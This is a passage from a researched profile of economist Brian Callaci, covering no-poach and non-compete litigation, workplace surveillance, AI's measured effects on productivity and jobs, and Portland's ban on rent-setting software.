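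In 2022 a district judge took the second view and ruled for McDonald's. He thought Deslandes had plenty of other places to work, because there were two McDonald's restaurants and at least 42 other fast-food outlets within three miles of her home. The FTC and the Justice Department argued in a brief to the appeals court that he had used the wrong test. *L&E Scholars Argue that ‘No-Poach’ Clause Isn’t Inherently Anti-Competitive* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2023) describes an opposing brief, in which scholars stressed the need to define the labor market properly. The Seventh Circuit revived the case in August 2023. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023), the appeals court suggested that judges should examine the facts more closely before accepting such a clause as a legitimate part of a franchise agreement.

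Callaci and colleagues argue that their findings support the appeals court. If the other restaurants had been equally good alternatives, ending the clause should have made little difference to pay. But a national average does not show what happened near Deslandes's home. That mattered because, as Competition Policy International reports, the district court had refused to let the workers sue as a class, so each had to prove harm in her own market.

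No court decided whether the clause had lowered pay. McDonald's failed to get the Supreme Court to overturn the appeals ruling, and the two sides discussed a settlement in December 2025. On December 24, Restaurant Dive reports, they told the court the case was over but gave no details. The workers cannot bring the same claims again. McDonald's no longer uses the clause. But when the study came out in 2024, chains that had not signed agreements with Washington State could still use no-poach clauses outside Minnesota, which had banned them.

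### The campaign against non-competes

Callaci and the Open Markets Institute have put more public effort into opposing non-compete clauses, which restrict workers more than no-poach clauses do because they can keep a worker from joining any rival business. In 2019 Open Markets led a coalition that asked the FTC to ban non-competes, and the agency proposed a ban in January 2023.

That May, Callaci urged New York's legislators to pass a state ban as well. In his *Testimony Before the Senate Standing Committee on Labor* (2023), he relied on other economists' research and presented some of it in its most favorable form. He cited a study of Oregon's 2008 ban for wage gains of "as much as 14%-21%." Two months later, the draft of the no-poach paper cited the same study for a gain of 2 to 3 percent. The smaller figure is the average for all hourly workers, while the larger is an upper estimate for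 the minority who had signed non-competes and assumes that nobody else benefited.

He also cited an FTC estimate that non-competes cost workers $300 billion a year. The agency's later estimate was much more cautious. Open Markets Institute's *Federal Trade Commission Turns Its Back on Workers* reports that the FTC expected its final rule to raise wages by a total of just over $400 billion over a decade.

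Callaci argued that non-competes discourage workers from learning new skills, because they cannot take those skills to a better job. He added that employers do not value the clauses much. When Washington State banned non-competes for people earning under $100,000, employers could have kept them by giving small raises to staff just below that threshold, and few did. But he also told the senators that non-competes deter workers from leaving even where courts will not enforce them. If so, the lack of raises doesn't show that employers placed little value on the clauses, because unenforceable ones may have worked well enough. The New York bill passed the legislature, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2023.

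In Minnesota, Callaci was defending an existing ban on non-competes. A Republican bill would have allowed them for researchers and others with access to trade secrets who earned at least $120,000, and for anyone earning $500,000 (Scholin 2025, *Bill Summary H.F. 1768*). Callaci testified on March 11, 2025 and asked legislators to make no exceptions for income or occupation. The no-poach study offers little evidence about high earners, because nine in ten salaries advertised by its chains were below about $53,000. He had better evidence in New York, where he cited a 4 percent wage gain for technology workers after Hawaii stopped enforcing their non-competes. He also argued there that large companies use non-competes to keep specialists away from smaller rivals.

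The newspaper columnist Ramstad had supported Minnesota's ban on noncompetes, but he wrote in *Effort to change the ban on noncompetes emerges in the Legislature* that he had heard it was driving research work out of the state. None of the companies he asked would say so on the record. The committee sent the bill to the full House on the day Callaci testified, and in May House Republicans added a partial rollback of the ban to a larger jobs bill. The Minnesota House reported that negotiators from the two chambers rejected the rollback, so the ban remained in place.

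The FTC adopted its non-compete rule in April 2024, but a Texas judge stopped it from taking effect that August. In 2025 Open Markets and 16 other organizations, including Callaci's former employer the Strategic Organizing Center, wrote to the agency's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, urging him to defend the rule. The letter combined legal arguments with economic evidence on non-competes, according to Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Leads Letter to FTC Chairman Ferguson*. On September 5 the FTC dropped its appeal and accepted that the rule was void. Ferguson objected in the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the rule would have canceled thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states.

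The FTC now challenges non-competes case by case. The Open Markets Institute objects that a worker who complains could wait years to learn whether her clause is valid, and that tens of millions of people have signed non-competes.

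## Workplace surveillance, pricing algorithms and AI

Companies can hold down pay through technology as well as contracts. In *Digital Scab, Digital Snitch*, which he wrote at Data & Society and published in Phenomenal World in 2020, Callaci argued that worry about robots taking jobs drew attention away from the spread of software that makes people work harder. He later testified against software that landlords use to set rents. He has said much less publicly about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

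### Machines that replace and machines that watch

Callaci distinguished two kinds of technology that people often lump together, digital scabs and digital snitches. A digital scab replaces a worker, as a strikebreaker does. One example is the steam hammer in the American folk legend of John Henry, who worked himself to death trying to keep up with it. A digital snitch leaves the worker in the job and reports her pace to the employer.

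In late February 2020 Callaci toured an Amazon warehouse in Edison, New Jersey, expecting to see impressive automation. Robots carried shelves across the building, which people with forklifts used to do, but people still loaded the shelves, picked items off them and packed the boxes. Clocks over their shoulders counted down the time left for each task, and Amazon tracked who fell behind. Someone had posted a complaint in Spanish, "They think robots work here," on the digital suggestion board in the lobby.

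Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor or discipline work. Marriott, for example, timed its housekeepers with an app that also showed where they were in the hotel. The gig platforms Handy and TaskRabbit recorded when workers arrived at a job and when they left. In a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner, 22 percent of firms worldwide used data on employees' movements, and 17 percent used data on what they did at their computers.

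Callaci counted these tools as power-biased technology, a concept from Skott and Guy that he also applied to franchise contracts. He argued that companies able to monitor workers this closely rely on the threat of dismissal instead of motivating them with good wages and the prospect of promotion.

Automation can raise living standards more than surveillance can, because surveillance is limited by how fast a person can move. A robot lets a worker produce more with the same effort, and engineers can keep improving it. As goods get cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere, although the worker the robot replaced may still be worse off. Callaci took this contrast from Marx, who expected automation to shorten the working day eventually. He suggested that Marx's analysis might be "too kind" to a capitalism that had gone back to making people work harder.

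### What productivity figures leave out

Suppose an Amazon packer finishes 50 boxes an hour. With a machine that tapes the boxes shut, she might finish 60 without working any harder. With a countdown clock instead, she might also finish 60, but by rushing. Official productivity figures measure output per hour of work, so her productivity rises by 20 percent in both cases, and the extra strain in the second isn't counted.

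Callaci used the same statistics to argue that no robot revolution was under way. American productivity outside farming grew by an average of 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 1.3 percent a year after the financial crisis of 2007. Growth had briefly reached 2.7 percent in the early 2000s, but he attributed that largely to the way statisticians count improvements in computers. He thought slow growth was about what one would expect if companies were extracting effort from workers instead of automating.

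That inference is weak. Slow growth is good evidence against rapid automation, but productivity would also grow slowly if companies were doing little of either. Callaci had better evidence from studies of particular workplaces. Beth Gutelius and Nik Theodore found that closer management and harder work had mattered more than automation in warehouses. Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton examined a large firm that recorded each worker's output by computer. Most of its productivity growth from 2006 to 2010 came from people working harder, and they worked harder still where local unemployment had risen.

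Callaci concluded that surveillance and the fear of unemployment reinforce each other. This is plausible, but the firm monitored its workers in both good and bad economic times, so the study is better evidence for the effect of unemployment than of monitoring. Measuring the effect of monitoring would require a comparison with a similar firm that didn't track its staff.

### AI, productivity and jobs since 2020

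Callaci was describing the economy before ChatGPT. Productivity has risen notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, according to Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, but a small set of industries produced most of the gain. Industries that use more AI have tended to grow faster, yet AI use explains little of the overall improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly think the pickup probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread.

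As of mid-2026, national productivity figures still showed no AI revolution, though probably for a different reason than the one Callaci gave in 2020. Most companies used AI lightly or not at all, and Carollo and colleagues expect large effects later. Executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains than the researchers could measure. Those gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. This doesn't fit well with the picture of AI as a digital snitch, but executives may not be the best people to ask about the strain on their staff.

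The total number of jobs has not changed much either. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) noted in July that financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI, while data on output and employment showed few signs of a broad transformation. National totals can hide losses in particular groups, and researchers worry most about young workers. The HSJ Chronicle (2026) reports that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This figure compares them with other workers, so it doesn't mean that 16 percent of them lost their jobs.

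Researchers disagree about how conclusive such findings are. *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a Brookings review of recent studies, found the evidence inconclusive and called claims of harm to particular groups premature. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but they think most of the change is still to come.

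Some forecasts are much more dramatic. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who believes AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The economist Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had about 35 people. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with today's AI could do most of the council's work, though no council has yet tried this.

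In Callaci's terms, the AI Furman describes is a scab, because it would do the analysts' work, while Amazon's clocks only hurried the packers. The fear of replacement is therefore harder to treat as a distraction now than it was in 2020. But these studies measure jobs and output, which can't show whether employers are also using AI to watch people more closely. The recent rise in productivity is ambiguous in the same way as the packer's 60 boxes, since output per hour would go up whether people had better tools or less time to rest.

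### Rent-setting software in Portland

The argument over rent-setting software was also about whether a program makes a business more efficient or just more powerful. On April 2, 2025, Callaci testified to the city council in Portland, Oregon, which was considering a ban on the software. The main target was RealPage, which has more than 80 percent of the market, according to the City of Portland's *Amend Affordable Housing Code to add prohibition of anti-competitive rental practices*.

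Landlords who use such software send in data on their rents and vacancies. The software combines this with data from other landlords, predicts what tenants will pay and recommends a monthly rent. According to Axios (2025), the federal government and several states have accused RealPage of using sensitive, nonpublic information that lets competing landlords push up rents. The city calls the software AI and lists regression models, neural networks and forecasting among the software's methods. But it isn't generative AI, so Callaci's opinion of chatbots can't be inferred from his testimony about it.

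An invented example shows why pooled data could raise rents. Two landlords on the same street each own 110 apartments and rent out 100 of them at $1,500 a month, so each collects $150,000. If one raises her rent to $1,600, ten of her tenants move across the street and her income falls to $144,000. If both raise their rents to $1,600, tenants have no cheaper option nearby, so each landlord loses only two tenants and collects $156,800.

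Neither landlord would normally risk going first, and antitrust law forbids them to agree on it. But a program that has both landlords' figures can recommend $1,600 to both without the two speaking. Callaci therefore calls the practice collusion. Open Markets Institute's *Testimony to the Portland (OR) City Council by Chief Economist Brian Callaci* summarizes his argument that collusion between rivals is illegal whether it happens in a smoke-filled room or on the internet. The Justice Department's complaint against RealPage supports his reading. It quotes the company telling landlords that once enough of them used the software, they would "move in unison versus against each other."

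RealPage's lobbyist, Joe Gardner, told the council that the company never forces landlords to raise prices, and that users mostly don't follow its recommendations and just use the data to inform their own decisions (Zielinski, 2025, *Portland hears polarizing testimony on policy to ban rent pricing software*). If that is true, the scheme in the example could easily fail, because a landlord who raised her rent couldn't rely on the other to do the same. But the data can matter even when landlords ignore the recommended price, because a landlord who learns that her rivals are nearly full knows that her tenants have few places to go.

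The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization based in Portland, also opposed the ban. In *Testimony of Geoffrey Manne & Eric Fruits to City of Portland* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2025), Manne and Fruits drew on economics and antitrust law to argue that pricing software can make a competitive market more efficient when landlords use it properly. They urged the city to address high rents by increasing the housing supply and encouraging competition.

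Callaci told the council that the evidence strongly suggested the algorithms "do in fact drive rents higher and not lower." Higher rents alone don't prove collusion, because a landlord who had been undercharging might raise the rent after any good market analysis, including one that used only public data. The case for a ban depends on how much of the increase comes from competitors' private information, which his remark doesn't establish.

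#### The $25 estimate

Callaci also gave the council evidence that the software adds an estimated $25 a month to renters' costs. In its summary of his testimony, the Open Markets Institute doesn't identify the study behind the estimate or make clear whether it is an average for all renters or only for those whose landlords use the software.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost to renters at $70 a month, but only in buildings where landlords use the software. Companies named in the rent-setting lawsuits manage 16 percent of apartments and other multifamily homes in the Portland area. If the software cost renters $70 a month in exactly those homes and nothing elsewhere, the average across all multifamily homes would be about $11. An average of $25 across all renters would therefore be a much bigger claim than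 $25 in the affected buildings.

RealPage rejected the White House estimate of $3.8 billion nationwide for 2023. In Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025), a company spokeswoman said that the council had never contacted RealPage and that its report was "riddled with flawed assumptions."

#### How the ban passed

More than 100 people signed up to testify, and the hearing ran into a second day. Street Roots (2025) reports that some lobbyists and landlords threatened to leave the city. Several landlords told the council that the wording was vague and would drive away investment when Portland was struggling to build enough homes.

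RealPage sued Berkeley, California, on the day Callaci testified, claiming that a similar ban there violated its right to free speech. Gardner warned that Portland could face "lengthy and expensive court cases" too. The council paused the proposal, and the office of Councilor Angelita Morillo, who had introduced it, rewrote it to make it harder to challenge. The new version let a landlord coordinate rents across its own properties. That November, Zielinski (2025) reported in *Portland City Council to vote on proposal to ban rent-setting software* that councilors had also exempted landlords with fewer than six apartments.

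The council then passed the ban by eight votes to two, with two members absent. It can fine a landlord up to $1,000 a month for charging a rent that violates the ban, and tenants can sue. Landlords can still legally use published market reports to find out what others charge. Prosper Portland, the city's economic development agency, couldn't forecast the effect on rents and warned that the ban might discourage investors.

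In August, Seattle had adopted a ban similar to Portland's. The legislatures of New York and California had also acted. Oregon had settled its own case against Greystar, a national property manager, which agreed to stop using outside pricing services such as RealPage.

### Who will build the housing?

Opponents of the ban kept saying that Portland needed more homes. The White House economists, who partly agreed, said that too little housing was the root cause of high costs and that weak competition was an additional cause. Two months after his testimony, Callaci also wrote about supply, in *To Get Abundance, We Need to Discipline Capital* (Jacobin, 2025).

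Callaci was responding to the "abundance agenda," which the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson set out in their book *Abundance*. Its supporters argue that excessive regulation stops America from building enough housing and clean energy. Callaci wrote that private capital is less like a caged tiger than a lazy house cat, and he doubts that investors would rush to build if the rules went away.

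His main reason is the risk of spending heavily on a factory that may later stand idle. Suppose a turbine manufacturer sells 100 turbines a year, and demand jumps. It could build a $200 million plant and earn an extra $50 million a year, but it would need four good years to recover the money. Or it could raise its price by $300,000 and earn an extra $30 million a year from the turbines it already makes, with no new debt. If a rival were ready to expand, the manufacturer would lose customers by raising its price. In an industry with few competitors, raising the price is the safer choice, so Callaci concluded that abundance requires strong antitrust enforcement.

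When a city allows apartments on a plot, the plot becomes more valuable, and the owner may hold it for years in case building becomes more profitable later. Construction can therefore be slow after a zoning change, but this isn't an argument for keeping strict zoning. Callaci accepts some reform, particularly in wealthy suburbs, though he doesn't expect it to produce a building boom on its own.

Callaci would rather have the government invest directly, since it can borrow more cheaply than anyone else. Steady public spending on social housing would smooth out construction's booms and busts. It would also make it safer for building unions to train more apprentices, who might otherwise finish just as the work ran out. He pointed out that subsidies already reduce the risk for investors and asked why workers shouldn't get the same protection.

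Callaci did not discuss AI in the essay, but the AI boom is a difficult case for it. Companies have sharply increased their spending on data centers and chips, partly to meet demand they only expect, whereas a company that behaved like the essay's lazy house cat would have waited. The boom fits better with his claim that private capital goes where it sees profit, whether or not the public needs what it builds. Memory chip prices have also climbed as data centers buy more of them. One would expect this from his turbine argument, but prices would also rise in a competitive market until new factories opened.

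Callaci discussed AI and jobs in at least one interview, The Sling's *Slingshot Episode 28*, in 2026. The episode's description lists AI's impact on labor markets as a topic, alongside his book and the no-poach study, but doesn't give his view. His Open Markets Institute profile lists his subjects as market structure, antitrust law and their effects on worker and employer power, and doesn't mention AI.
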